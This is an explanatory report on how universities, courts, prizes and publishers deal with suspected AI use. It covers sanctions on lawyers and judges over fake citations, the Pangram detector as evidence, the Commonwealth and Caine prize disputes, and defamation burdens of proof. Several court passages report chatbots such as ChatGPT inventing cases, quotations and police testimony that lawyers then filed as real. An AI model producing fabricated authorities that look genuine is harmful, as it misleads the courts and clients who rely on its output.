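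The ladder depends on people answering honestly. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia warn that people who suspect that declaring invites scrutiny will declare less if an institution doesn't specify how it will use declarations. The student in CS072503 admitted using AI and received the same zero that a panel might have given after a denial. The OIA was right that the penalty followed the rules, but other students may conclude that they should admit nothing. A university could reduce that risk by publishing in advance how much an early admission lowers the penalty.

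## How courts deal with lawyers and judges who use AI

A university that suspects a student of using AI usually has to work out how the student wrote the essay, but a court that suspects a lawyer can often check the brief's citations instead. Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and each citation gives the volume and page where the decision should appear. If no such decision exists, or it concerns something else, the lawyer has misled the court, whether or not a chatbot wrote the brief. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for checking citations.

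### What a signature settles

In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, considered the discipline of two immigration lawyers, Mike Sethi and William Rounds, who were responsible for briefs that cited nonexistent cases. The judges wrote that lawyers break the rules when they sign and file a bad brief, not when they research or draft it. Whether anyone at the firm had used AI was "ultimately irrelevant" to the discipline, except where it bore on the duty of candor, the duty to be honest with the court.

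The court doesn't have to prove that anyone used AI, because the false citation is itself the breach and the signature establishes who is responsible. Law graduates without licenses wrote the briefs Sethi signed, no licensed lawyer read the cases they cited, and the firm said it had banned AI. The judges still held Sethi responsible, because his signature vouched for the contents. A ministry that publishes a consultant's report seldom signs anything comparable, so its critics have to argue about who is responsible for the errors.

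The Nebraska Supreme Court has twice acted without deciding whether a lawyer used AI. In March 2026 it considered a divorce appeal in which the brief, by Omaha lawyer Greg Lake, contained 57 defective citations. The other side blamed AI and Lake denied using it, according to the court's opinion in *Prososki v. Regan*. Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026) reports that the court called the brief "potentially AI-generated", but the court relied on duties that apply to every brief. It struck the brief, dismissed his client's appeal and referred Lake to the state's disciplinary counsel. Legal AI Governance, a website that tracks such rulings, reports that he was suspended in April.

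On December 4, 2026, the same court considered two invented citations in *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked them properly, but said nobody had used generative AI to write that part of the brief. The justices removed the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred her for discipline without determining where the citations came from. According to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026), a commercial tracker of AI failures nevertheless listed generative AI as the system involved, so citing that entry as proof of AI use would go beyond what the court found.

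The same problem affects larger counts. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist who teaches at HEC Paris, maintains the best-known list of court decisions about AI-invented material. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, analyzed his list in October and found 587 American entries involving lawyers. The list gave the AI tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified" in 466 of them, about four in five.

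### From a suspicious citation to a penalty

In civil cases before US federal trial courts, the main rule is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who signs a document certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing the law. The process usually goes like this:

1. The opposing lawyers or the judge find the problem. Opponents who want a penalty must first send their motion to the lawyer and wait 21 days, during which the lawyer can withdraw the document and avoid sanctions under that motion.
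2. A judge who acts without such a motion issues an order to show cause, which describes the suspected conduct and tells the lawyer to explain why the court shouldn't punish it.
3. The lawyer responds in writing, and sometimes also at a hearing.
4. The judge decides what happened and explains the decision.
5. The judge chooses a penalty, which under Rule 11 must be no heavier than is needed to deter a repetition.

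The order to show cause places a burden of production on the lawyer, who has to offer some explanation of the errors. The order must be specific enough for the lawyer to answer. In January 2026, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi threw out about $33,000 in sanctions against a lawyer named Shawn Jaffer, partly because he had not had enough opportunity to defend himself. Casemine's *Pre-Deprivation Notice Required for Rule 11 Sanctions* discusses that ruling.

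Heather Hersh, a lawyer at Jaffer's firm, had meanwhile filed a reply brief in the same appeal, and the judges found false quotations in it. According to Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, their order to show cause listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. Most of the cases were real, so checking that they existed would have missed the problem. Hersh replied that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. When the judges asked which ones, she named six services, two of which were generative AI products. The others were free databases, and the judges searched their case summaries and found none of the quotations.

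When the court asked directly about AI, Hersh said she had used it only to organize her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The judges found that she had used it to draft much or all of the brief, and fined her $2,500. That finding is well supported, because Hersh's explanations included claims that the judges could test, and those claims failed. Elrod also wrote that Hersh had probably used AI to write her response to the show-cause order, but gave no specific reason.

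The same three Fifth Circuit judges raised the charge against Hersh, investigated it and decided it. Adelphi University lost in court partly because one officer decided both a student's case and his appeal. The Fifth Circuit's process was fairer in that Hersh had the full list of errors and two chances to answer, and anyone can repeat the search using the published order.

Appeals courts discipline lawyers for "conduct unbecoming" a member of the bar under their own rules, not Rule 11. All federal courts also have an inherent power to punish abuse of their proceedings, which the Supreme Court described in *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991). A judge who uses this power to make a lawyer pay the other side's fees generally has to find bad faith, and several appeals courts require clear and convincing evidence of it. Under Rule 11, a judge normally considers only whether the lawyer's inquiry was reasonable.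 But the federal appeals court in New York also requires bad faith when a judge acts on their own initiative under Rule 11 and the lawyer has no chance to withdraw the document.

A false citation is strong evidence of carelessness but weak evidence of bad faith, because careless people rarely know that the case is invented. Judges therefore look at what the lawyer did next. They also treat "conscious avoidance" as a form of knowledge, meaning that the lawyer suspected something was false and chose not to check.

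### From *Mata v. Avianca* to the 2026 decisions

The first widely reported case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim in New York against an airline. His lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions invented by ChatGPT. When the airline and the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers stood by them and submitted purported copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel found bad faith and imposed a single $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*.

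In *Ayinde v. Haringey* in June 2025, the English High Court considered the conduct of Sarah Forey, a junior barrister who had cited five nonexistent cases in a housing claim against a London council and denied using AI to find them. The court concluded that either she had deliberately included fake citations, or she had used generative AI and her denial was untrue. It didn't have to decide which, because either was serious enough to justify proceedings for contempt of court. The judges chose not to start proceedings, partly because contempt requires proof to the criminal standard and some facts about her training were in dispute, and referred her to her regulator instead.

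The court heard that case together with one in which 18 of 45 authorities did not exist. In the second case, the client had done the research with AI, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. The judges thought the solicitor had been careless but saw no reason to believe he knew the citations were false, so they did not find the threshold for contempt met, but they referred him to his regulator.

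A month later, in *Johnson v. Dunn*, Judge Anna Manasco sanctioned three lawyers defending Alabama's former prison commissioner after one of them added ChatGPT's citations to two motions without checking them. She thought fines were no longer deterring lawyers, so she publicly reprimanded the three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She did not punish their firm, Butler Snow, because she found it had acted reasonably. Someone accusing an institution over an employee's AI use should expect it to argue that it acted reasonably too, and needs to find out what it had told its staff and whether it enforced its rules.

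Judges have since used a wide range of penalties. In May 2026 a federal judge in Maine ordered a lawyer to take a course on AI and set up checking procedures at her firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026). In June both sides in a Mississippi fee dispute, *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, were found to have cited material that AI had made up. The law firm Steptoe reports that the judge removed all four lawyers and barred two of them from the district's courts for two years. In September New Mexico's Supreme Court held a defense lawyer in contempt over a murder appeal brief that included police testimony and witnesses invented by ChatGPT, according to Scarcella's *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* (2026).

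*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026. The quarterly count fell from 462 at the start of the year to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models, but courts may also be missing more errors. The Fifth and Ninth Circuits both warn that the typical error is shifting from an invented case to a real case that doesn't support the argument, which a judge can detect only by reading the cited case. Opposing lawyers miss errors too. The government never mentioned the invented cases in *LNU*, and judges have begun to admonish lawyers who overlook an opponent's fakes, according to *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* (Robert, 2026).

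People representing themselves account for more entries on the list than lawyers do. Vaquill AI found that only 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction. The list doesn't measure how often lawyers misuse AI, since nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged.

### What candor is worth

In *LNU*, Sethi asked the court to correct two "typographical errors". He wanted to replace "Eduardo v. Garland, 28 F.4th 742" with the real case *Udo v. Garland*, 32 F.4th 1198. The name, volume and page were all different, and *Udo* didn't support his point. At the hearing, Rounds told the judges three times that AI "was not used", but minutes later conceded that it was "possible". The lawyers eventually accepted that AI use was more likely than not.

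The judges inferred that both men had known the typing explanation was false. They also held that Rounds could not have been certain that nobody used AI, and that candor includes admitting uncertainty. They suspended both lawyers from practicing before the court for six months, fined them $2,500 each, and ordered the firm's lawyers to declare any AI use in their filings for two years. They added that an early admission and apology might have earned a lighter penalty. Institutions often make Rounds's mistake when a spokesperson denies AI use without asking the people who wrote the document.

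The table compares six cases. Details of the Colorado and Oregon cases come from Vaquill AI, and details of the Tenth Circuit case come from Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026).

| Case | Conduct after the error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) | Stood by the cases and supplied fake copies | $5,000, shared with the firm |
| *People v. Crabill* (Colorado, 2023) | Noticed before the hearing, stayed silent, blamed an intern | Suspension of a year and a day, 90 days of it served |
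| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (Oregon, 2025) | Deleted the fake cases but kept the claims they supported | $110,204 |
| *Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines* (Tenth Circuit, 2026) | Admitted using AI | $1,000 and a disciplinary referral |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* (Fifth Circuit, 2026) | Blamed public databases | $2,500 |
| *LNU v. Blanche* (Ninth Circuit, 2026) | Blamed typing errors and denied AI use | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension |

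These cases differ in other ways, such as the number of false citations, and the dollar figures in Vaquill AI's data mix penalties with the other side's legal fees. The judges' opinions are better evidence. Elrod, like the judges in *LNU*, wrote that a more forthcoming lawyer would probably have received a lighter sanction. But candor doesn't guarantee leniency. The lawyer who used ChatGPT in *Johnson v. Dunn* admitted it and apologized, and Manasco still removed him from the case.

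### Pangram in a Texas prosecution

All of these cases began with errors that anyone could check. In November 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that Justice Department lawyers were using the AI-text detector Pangram against opposing counsel. They had prosecuted Khalwinder Bhengura, an immigrant in Texas, on charges of registering and voting in the 2024 election as a noncitizen, and a jury had convicted him on two of three counts. The prosecutors ran several of the defense's filings through Pangram and submitted the results as exhibits. They wrote, "This case has turned into defense by ChatGPT" (Cole 2026, *'Defense by ChatGPT'*).

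Some of the filings stated that a generative AI tool helped prepare parts of them, as a new local rule required. According to Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Uses Pangram AI Detector Against Defense Attorneys* (2026), 404 Media called Pangram's results mixed and did not think they showed that AI had written the briefs in full. The prosecutors argued in their filing that most of the text Pangram didn't flag was quoted from cases, evidence and other people. Mario Herrera, one of the defense lawyers, said that he and a colleague turned to AI after her medical emergency left them short of time, that he reviewed and edited the text, and that the government had identified no false citations.

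The detector score added almost nothing for a filing that disclosed AI help, because AI use was no longer in dispute. The remaining question was whether the lawyers had exercised their own judgment, and detectors are poor at distinguishing AI drafting from AI editing.

The Pangram score could have mattered for a filing with no disclosure. Suppose the lawyers' admitted AI use elsewhere made it 50 percent likely that they had used it in that filing. If Pangram catches 97 percent of AI text and wrongly flags 5 percent of human-written briefs, a flag would raise the probability to about 95 percent. The prosecutors would have had good evidence of undisclosed AI use, provided the rule was in force when the lawyers filed the document. But the prosecutors were mainly arguing that the motions were meritless and wasted the government's time. Judge Mark Pittman agreed that the filings made "superficially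 persuasive but fundamentally meritless arguments", which he could tell by reading them.

### Would the score count as expert evidence?

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The side that offers an expert must show that the testimony will more likely than not help decide the case, rest on sufficient facts and apply reliable methods in a reliable way. *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) gave judges a list of questions for assessing a method. For a Pangram score on a legal brief, the answers are uneven:

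| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does it help settle a disputed point? | Only if the lawyer denies or hasn't disclosed AI use |
| Has anyone tested the method? | Yes, on essays, news, fiction and academic writing, but the main tests didn't report a separate rate for briefs |
| What is the error rate? | Close to zero for wholly human prose in those tests, unknown for briefs |
| Have other experts examined it? | Researchers have published several tests, though the software is proprietary |
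| Do standards control its use? | Users choose the version, the excerpt and how to count "mixed" results |
| Do specialists generally accept it? | Many accept it for long English texts, others object to any use against individuals |
| Was it applied reliably here? | That would require a control, such as the same lawyers' older briefs |

When Stanford researchers scanned California complaints, the results depended heavily on the detector's settings, so a court should not assume that results for essays carry over to legal documents. The prosecutors could easily have tested Pangram on briefs that Bhengura's three lawyers filed before ChatGPT's release and reported how many it flagged. Federal court filings are public, and the three lawyers had decades of practice between them.

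With that control and a witness who could explain the error rates under cross-examination, testimony about a flag on an undisclosed filing might well satisfy Rule 702. A printout alone should not, because nobody can cross-examine it. In August 2025 the federal judiciary's rules committee published a draft Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's tests to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. The prosecutors had attached their scans to a written argument for a judge, and the safeguards for jury trials have less force in that setting. A judge can still ask the same questions before giving the score any weight.

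Pangram rarely flags wholly human prose, so Herrera was too dismissive when he told 404 Media that it "cannot determine who wrote a document". He was right that it can't show whether the law in a brief is correct.

### The government's own filings

On November 17, the Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility released findings against two of the department's lawyers. According to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ watchdog flags own lawyers over AI fabrications, lies to court* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg Law, one had used AI to draft a filing with invented quotations and then misled the court about it. The office found that he had done so "knowingly and intentionally". The summary does not name him, but it matches the case of Rudy Renfer, a government lawyer in North Carolina who lost his job in March. The second lawyer had uploaded documents to a public AI program in breach of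 a protective order restricting who may see them.

An AI detector would be little help in either case. Anyone could have found Renfer's false quotations by looking them up, and his misleading answers were a breach whether or not Pangram flagged his writing as AI-generated. The second lawyer's offense concerned the information entered into the model, so there may have been no AI-written document to scan. The Justice Department's conduct doesn't excuse defense lawyers in Texas, but it undercuts the suggestion that AI-assisted briefs are a problem specific to defense lawyers. In July another federal judge wrote that a Justice Department filing cited a nonexistent case and was probably AI-generated, according to Raw Story's *Todd Blanche reamed by Trump judge after using AI* (2026).

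The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 affected by undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), kept by a barrister, reached 100 confirmed and suspected cases in October. In one assault case, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with the victim's mother and asked for the "most tear-jerking" victim statement, to get the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal condemned this but left the four-year sentence in place. The officer's prompt showed how and why he had produced the statement, which an analysis of its style could not have done.

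Crown prosecutor Ravinder Dhillon relied on a nonexistent case to defend a decision to prosecute a child. High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". The *Guardian* understood that the case came from an AI answer to an internet search, according to *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post that quotes its report. If so, Dhillon may have used generative AI unintentionally, and a rule requiring people to declare AI use needs to specify whether that counts.

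### When the judge's order is wrong

In July 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew a decision in a securities lawsuit. A lawyer had pointed out that it misreported the outcomes of earlier cases and contained quotations that didn't appear in them. The same month Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, replaced an order that had paused a state law against diversity programs in public education. State lawyers had noticed that the order named people who weren't parties to the case and quoted statements that weren't in the record. Wingate blamed clerical errors and declined to explain further.

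The facts came out in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges. Neals replied that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against his policy. Wingate replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks. Opposing lawyers had found the errors by reading the sources, and neither they nor Grassley needed AI-detection software.

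Wingate took about three months to give an explanation that the Ninth Circuit now expects from lawyers immediately. Neither judge faced a penalty like those that courts impose on lawyers. One reason is that few people can investigate a federal judge:

- An appeals court can overturn the decision, but it reviews the reasoning and not how the judge's office produced it.
- Anyone can file a misconduct complaint, which goes to the chief judge of the circuit. The chief judge must normally dismiss a complaint that merely attacks the merits of a ruling.
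- A council of judges can reprimand a colleague or stop assigning them new cases for a time.
- Congress can ask questions, as Grassley did, and only Congress can remove a federal judge, by impeachment.

Outsiders can't request the drafts, because the federal freedom of information law doesn't cover the courts. State judges usually answer to a state conduct commission, whose powers vary.

Charlotin's list also includes some errors introduced by judges, which Elrod excluded when she counted the lawyers' cases. But a list of errors can't show how many opinions AI helped to write without mistakes. Testing for that would require comparing a court's recent opinions with its archive, as with a ministry's reports. Judges' archives are large and public, but judges don't always write their own opinions. Law clerks often draft them and commonly leave after a year or two, so a judge's style may change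 for reasons unrelated to AI. Judges also sometimes sign orders that the winning side has drafted. In June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a divorce-related ruling that relied on nonexistent cases, which had apparently come from the husband's lawyer. A detector might correctly flag such an order as AI-written even though the judge hadn't used AI.

Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, has argued against shaming judges for using AI. Shame encourages concealment, which is one practical reason to agree with him. Wingate's first explanation did not help anyone trying to prevent similar mistakes, and a judge who expects ridicule will probably say even less. Judges delegated drafting to clerks long before ChatGPT, and few people think an opinion is illegitimate because a clerk wrote the first version. If a model helps an overworked judge find a weakness in the argument or finish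 a ruling months sooner, the parties benefit.

One argument against judges using AI to write their opinions is that the losing party is entitled to know the reasons that persuaded the judge. A model asked to justify a result can produce a fluent argument that played no part in the decision. Delegating to a clerk carries some of the same risk, but a clerk has read the record, discusses the case with the judge, and can object.

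The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A judge who decides the case, writes out the reasons and has a model tighten the prose has given the parties what they are owed and shouldn't be shamed. A judge who lets a model choose the result has failed the parties, even if every citation is real. The Ninth Circuit's approach to lawyers looks only at what they sign, so it wouldn't catch this failure in a judge. An opponent can challenge a lawyer's bad argument and a judge can reject it, but a judge's ruling takes effect at once, and many litigants can't afford an appeal.

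A detector score can't distinguish those two judges, since both opinions might contain a lot of AI wording. A critic who has only the text should check whether it quotes accurately, describes the evidence correctly and answers the losing side's main arguments. Errors in any of these are grounds for an appeal, whoever made them, and a good reason to ask the judge how the opinion was prepared.

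## Public accusations against officials, companies and publishers

A judge who finds a fake quotation in a brief can order the lawyer to explain it, but reporters and social media users can only ask for an explanation, and they don't have to hear from the accused before publishing. Unless somebody sues, the accused institution usually investigates itself, as two literary prizes did in 2026.

### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

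The Commonwealth Foundation, an intergovernmental body in London, runs the Commonwealth Short Story Prize for unpublished fiction. The British literary magazine *Granta* had put the regional winners on its website since 2012, according to Kejera's *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (2026). In May 2026 the Caribbean winner was "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir, a little-known Trinidadian writer. On May 18, Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania professor who studies AI, wrote that it looked as if "a 100% AI generated story" had won, in a post reproduced in Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026). Readers mocked lines such as "her laugh is bright as zinc" and shared screenshots from the AI detector Pangram, according to The Atlantic's *The 'Granta' AI Fiction Scandal Changes Everything* (2026). Pangram also flagged one of the other four regional winners as fully AI-generated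 and another as partly AI-generated.

Scroll.in reports that Jenna Russell, a research scientist at Pangram who led the newspaper study, said the detector had flagged no winning story from before 2025. At five winners a year, that is about 65 stories. With no flags among 65, the false positive rate for such stories could still be as high as 4.6 percent. Even at that rate, three or more false flags among five stories would happen about once in 1,100 tries. However, the older stories had been on *Granta*'s public website for years, so Pangram could have trained on them, which would make the comparison less informative.

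In *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, Farook (2026), the foundation's director-general, replied on May 19 that all the shortlisted writers had said they used no AI and that the foundation had "confirmed this". When *The Atlantic* asked what that meant, Farook said the foundation had asked the winners again and they had repeated their denials.

*Granta*'s publisher, Rausing (2026), said in a statement that the magazine had shown the story to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and asked whether AI had generated it. Claude answered that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", but suggested that a few passages might be a human core that AI had elaborated. Rausing acknowledged that the verdict might reflect AI bias, and kept the stories online until the foundation reached a conclusion.

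Many people laughed at *Granta* for asking a chatbot. Desai and colleagues write that it was "not naive, but just a few months early". They tested how well models could tell whether a person or a model wrote a text's prose, a task on which guessing would score 50 percent. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 55 percent, GPT-5.2, from 2025, scored 75 percent, and Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 94 percent. Rausing did not say which version of Claude *Granta* had used. Claude's theory was that the text had a human core with AI elaboration, which is the hardest kind of text to judge. When a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote the prose, even Fable 5.2 recognized the prose as AI-written only 81 percent of the time.

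The larger mistake was asking about only one story. *Granta* could have shown Claude a few dozen of the earlier winners on its own website, which go back more than ten years. If Claude had also doubted stories from 2014, its answer about Nazir would have meant little. *Granta* published a chatbot's suspicion of a named writer and gave readers no way to judge how often the chatbot was wrong.

On June 22 the foundation cleared the regional winners. *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (Farook, 2026) reported that staff had interviewed all of them, examined drafts, time-stamped documents and notes, and were satisfied that AI "was not used to write the winning stories". Nazir won the overall prize eight days later (Scroll.in, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, 2026). By then *Granta* had ended its outside publishing partnerships, citing its editorial integrity.

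### What a better inquiry would have looked like

The foundation's second review was much better than its first, but the foundation published only its conclusion and the kinds of record it had seen. The Caine Prize for African Writing published more when it faced a similar accusation that October. According to *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026), *The Atlantic* had reported that Pangram flagged all of Simbarashe Kundizeza's winning story, "The Blue Fighter", except an excerpt from another writer's poem. Kundizeza denied using AI. The table compares the two organizations' reviews, using the Caine Prize's *Press* as the source for its review.

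| | Commonwealth Foundation | Caine Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Who examined the evidence | The foundation, after consulting its judges | The prize's interim director, with an independent digital forensic investigator |
| Who answered questions | The regional winners | The author, the judges and the magazine that first ran the story |
| Records | Drafts, time-stamped documents, notes | Metadata from four Word drafts, and documents from the author and the magazine |
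| Details published | None about any one story | Work from April to June 2025, with up to 27 hours of writing and editing |
| Result | Cleared | Cleared |

The Caine Prize did not report whether the text was written sentence by sentence or added in large blocks. Word's editing timer mostly measures how long a file stays open, so a 27-hour total is consistent with patient writing but doesn't prove it.

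The contents of the drafts matter because a good detector's flag can be strong evidence. If an imaginary story has a 1 percent prior probability of being AI-written, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 3,100 raises that to 97 percent. If the author then supplies dated drafts that 90 percent of honest authors could produce and 20 percent of dishonest ones could fake, the probability falls only to about 87 percent. If the drafts show revision so detailed that only 1 percent of dishonest authors could fake it, the probability falls to about 26 percent. The foundation may well have seen drafts that detailed, but readers have no way to know.

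The foundation refused to use detectors because feeding unpublished work into an AI product raises problems of consent and ownership. That concern applies to the 7,800 entries, but much less to the five winners, which were already on *Granta*'s website and had already been scanned by critics. Running a detector on the winning stories would have given the foundation a list of passages to ask each author about.

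Nazir's writing method also needed investigating. He told *The Observer* that because of health conditions he uses speech-to-text, followed by "minimal keyboard editing". RealClearBooks' *Don't Sleep on Readers* (2026) asks which program he used and whether it relied on generative AI to clean up the text. Some dictation programs use a language model to tidy a speaker's sentences. An author who used one could honestly deny writing with AI even if a detector correctly identified a model's wording. Nobody has shown that this happened to Nazir, and the foundation's statement does not mention dictation. An investigator could have asked him for the program's name and any saved recordings, then had him dictate a new page into it.

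A better inquiry would first have told each author exactly what the charge was, including whether software that polishes dictated speech counted as using AI. Someone outside the foundation would have led it, because the foundation was also defending its own judges. That person would have compared successive drafts in their original files and, with the authors' consent, scanned their unpublished stories from before ChatGPT. The published findings could then have described the evidence without printing anyone's drafts.

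### Who must prove what in a defamation suit

Someone who thinks an accusation against them is false and damaging can sue for defamation. A court would then consider whether the accusation is true, but which side has the burden of proof depends on the country.

| Question | England and Wales | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who proves whether the claim is true? | The publisher must prove it substantially true | The claimant must usually prove it false when it concerns a matter of public concern |
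| What if the publisher was careful but wrong? | It may have a defense if it reasonably believed that publishing was in the public interest | The claimant must also prove fault |
| Do officials face a higher bar? | No special rule | They must prove actual malice |
| Can a company sue? | Yes, if it shows serious financial loss or the likelihood of it | Yes |
| Can a government body sue? | Generally not | Generally not |

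The English rules come mainly from the Defamation Act 2013, which also requires claimants to show serious harm to reputation. If the evidence about AI use is evenly balanced, a newspaper could lose in London but win in New York over the same article, because an English publisher has to prove the accusation true, while an American claimant has to prove it false.

In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court held that a public official suing for defamation must show, by clear and convincing evidence, that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. This standard is called "actual malice", though it doesn't require spite. Later cases extended the rule to public figures and defined recklessness as publishing despite serious doubts about the truth. Private people generally have to prove at least negligence. Critics on the American right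 have campaigned against the Sullivan rule, but the Supreme Court left it in place in mid-2026 when it declined to hear the lawyer Alan Dershowitz's appeal against CNN, according to Techdirt's *actual malice*.

*Defamation in the AI Age*, an article by the law firm Haynes Boone, gives the example of a reporter who asks a chatbot about a football player and prints its answer unchecked. The chatbot has confused two players with the same name, and the misidentified player sues. A reporter who prints "AI wrote this" because a detector flagged the text takes a similar risk. Relying on one unchecked scan would usually be negligence at most. If the reporter also ran a second detector, got a clean result and left it out, the claimant would have evidence that the reporter seriously doubted the accusation.

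Warnings from a detector's maker could also matter. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, complained in December 2026 that many people seem to think the program is perfectly accurate. 송 (2026) reports in *팬그램 CEO, 사람 글 오탐은 1만 건에 1건이지만 혼합 글은 65.17%만 맞혔다* that it was 65.17 percent accurate on text that mixes human and AI writing. A publisher who had read that and still presented a "mixed" verdict as proof would find it harder to claim a reasonable belief.

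Most governments can't sue their critics for defamation. The House of Lords held in *Derbyshire County Council v. Times Newspapers* (1993) that an elected authority may not sue, because people must be free to criticize it. American courts reach the same result under the First Amendment. But an official can sue personally if the accusation identifies them. Saying that a ministry used a chatbot therefore carries little legal risk, but saying that the deputy minister had a chatbot write a document may carry a lot, at least in England.

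Suing is risky for a claimant who did use AI, because they would normally have to hand over their own drafts and chatbot logs.

### Stating a fact and giving an opinion

"She used AI" is a statement of fact, since evidence could show it to be true or false. "This detector scored her essay 70 percent" is also a statement of fact, but about a scan, and the accuser can prove it with a saved result. If the accuser states the score and adds "so I think she probably used AI", that conclusion is an opinion, and readers can see its basis and decide whether they agree. English law protects such an opinion if the writer honestly holds it, the article indicates its basis, and an honest person could have held it on the facts. American law gives similar protection to opinions based on facts that the writer discloses accurately.

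Adding "I think" doesn't turn a factual claim into an opinion. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the US Supreme Court said that a writer who calls someone a liar "in my opinion" may still imply that undisclosed facts prove it. In an early post about Nazir's story, Mollick wrote that it looked like an AI-generated story had won. Nabeel Qureshi, a writer and researcher, wrote that "a ChatGPT-generated story won a prestigious literary prize", according to Lovelace, in *Story award rejects claim winner used AI, despite mounting evidence*. Qureshi's sentence reads as fact, though he gave examples of the phrasing that convinced him, which helps readers judge the claim.

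| Wording | What it asserts | What the accuser needs |
|---|---|---|
| "The minister's office had AI write this answer" | Who did what | Evidence of the use and of who was responsible |
| "This answer is 100 percent AI-generated" | How every sentence came about | More than a detector's percentage |
| "Pangram 4.1 labelled 70 percent of this answer AI-written" | The result of a scan | The saved result |
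| "Given that result, and no flags on 300 older answers, I think a model probably drafted it" | An opinion, with its reasons | True and complete facts, and a sincere belief |

The third wording is still risky because readers may take a bare score as an accusation. An English court would ask whether an ordinary reader understood the article to mean that the person is guilty, that there are reasonable grounds to suspect them, or only that there are grounds to investigate. The publisher must prove whichever meaning the court finds. Attributing the charge to somebody else does not help much, because English law generally treats a person who repeats an accusation as having made it.

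Disclosed facts protect an opinion only if they are accurate, and reporting Pangram's percentage as a probability misstates the result.

### Should the institution have to prove how it wrote the document?

On November 11, 2026, NTB's *KI-detektor* (2026), a report by Norway's national news agency, described Pangram results for exchanges in the Storting, the Norwegian parliament. Pangram rated some of the ministers' answers 100 percent AI-generated, and rated many of the questions as largely AI-generated too. Anyone can scan the answers, but only the ministries know how they wrote them. Some people would therefore make the ministries prove it. Their argument has four premises:

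1. The institution holds the drafts, the software logs and the names of those who worked on the document, and outsiders don't.
2. Whoever holds the evidence should have to produce it.
3. A public body owes the public reasons for what it does, and people can't judge those reasons without knowing whether an official or a model supplied them.
4. A mistaken finding hurts an institution less than it hurts a student, so institutions can bear more risk of error.

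The conclusion is that an accused institution should have to show that it did not use AI improperly, and should lose if it can't.

The first premise is mostly true, though a consultant may hold the records instead. The second is a familiar legal idea, but it supports only a burden of production, which means a ministry would have to hand over its drafts and logs but not convince everyone that they are complete.

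The third premise applies most strongly to decisions about particular people, such as refusing a visa. It applies almost as strongly to a minister's answer to parliament, because members rely on the answer to hold the government to account. A company's marketing report or a magazine's choice of stories usually creates no comparable duty. Even where the duty applies, an official can still meet it after using a model to tidy the sentences, as a judge can.

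The fourth premise concerns the standard of proof, or how sure a decision-maker should be. If a false finding does a ministry little harm, a critic could use the balance of probabilities against it and a stricter standard against a student. The accuser would still bear the burden of proof.

The premise also fails for some accused parties, such as authors, whose position is much closer to a student's than to a ministry's. Hachette, one of the largest publishers, cancelled the American edition of the horror novel *Shy Girl* a day after *The New York Times* brought it evidence of AI use, according to Newser's *Horror Novel Canceled After Allegations That It Was AI-Generated* (2026). The author, Mia Ballard, said that an editor she had hired used AI, and then took her social media accounts offline. People still disagree about how she wrote the book, according to University of Liverpool's *A popular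 horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (2026). Another author, Falade, lost a $2 million book deal because he couldn't convince his agents that he had written the book himself. Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026) says it is possible, even likely, that he was telling the truth.

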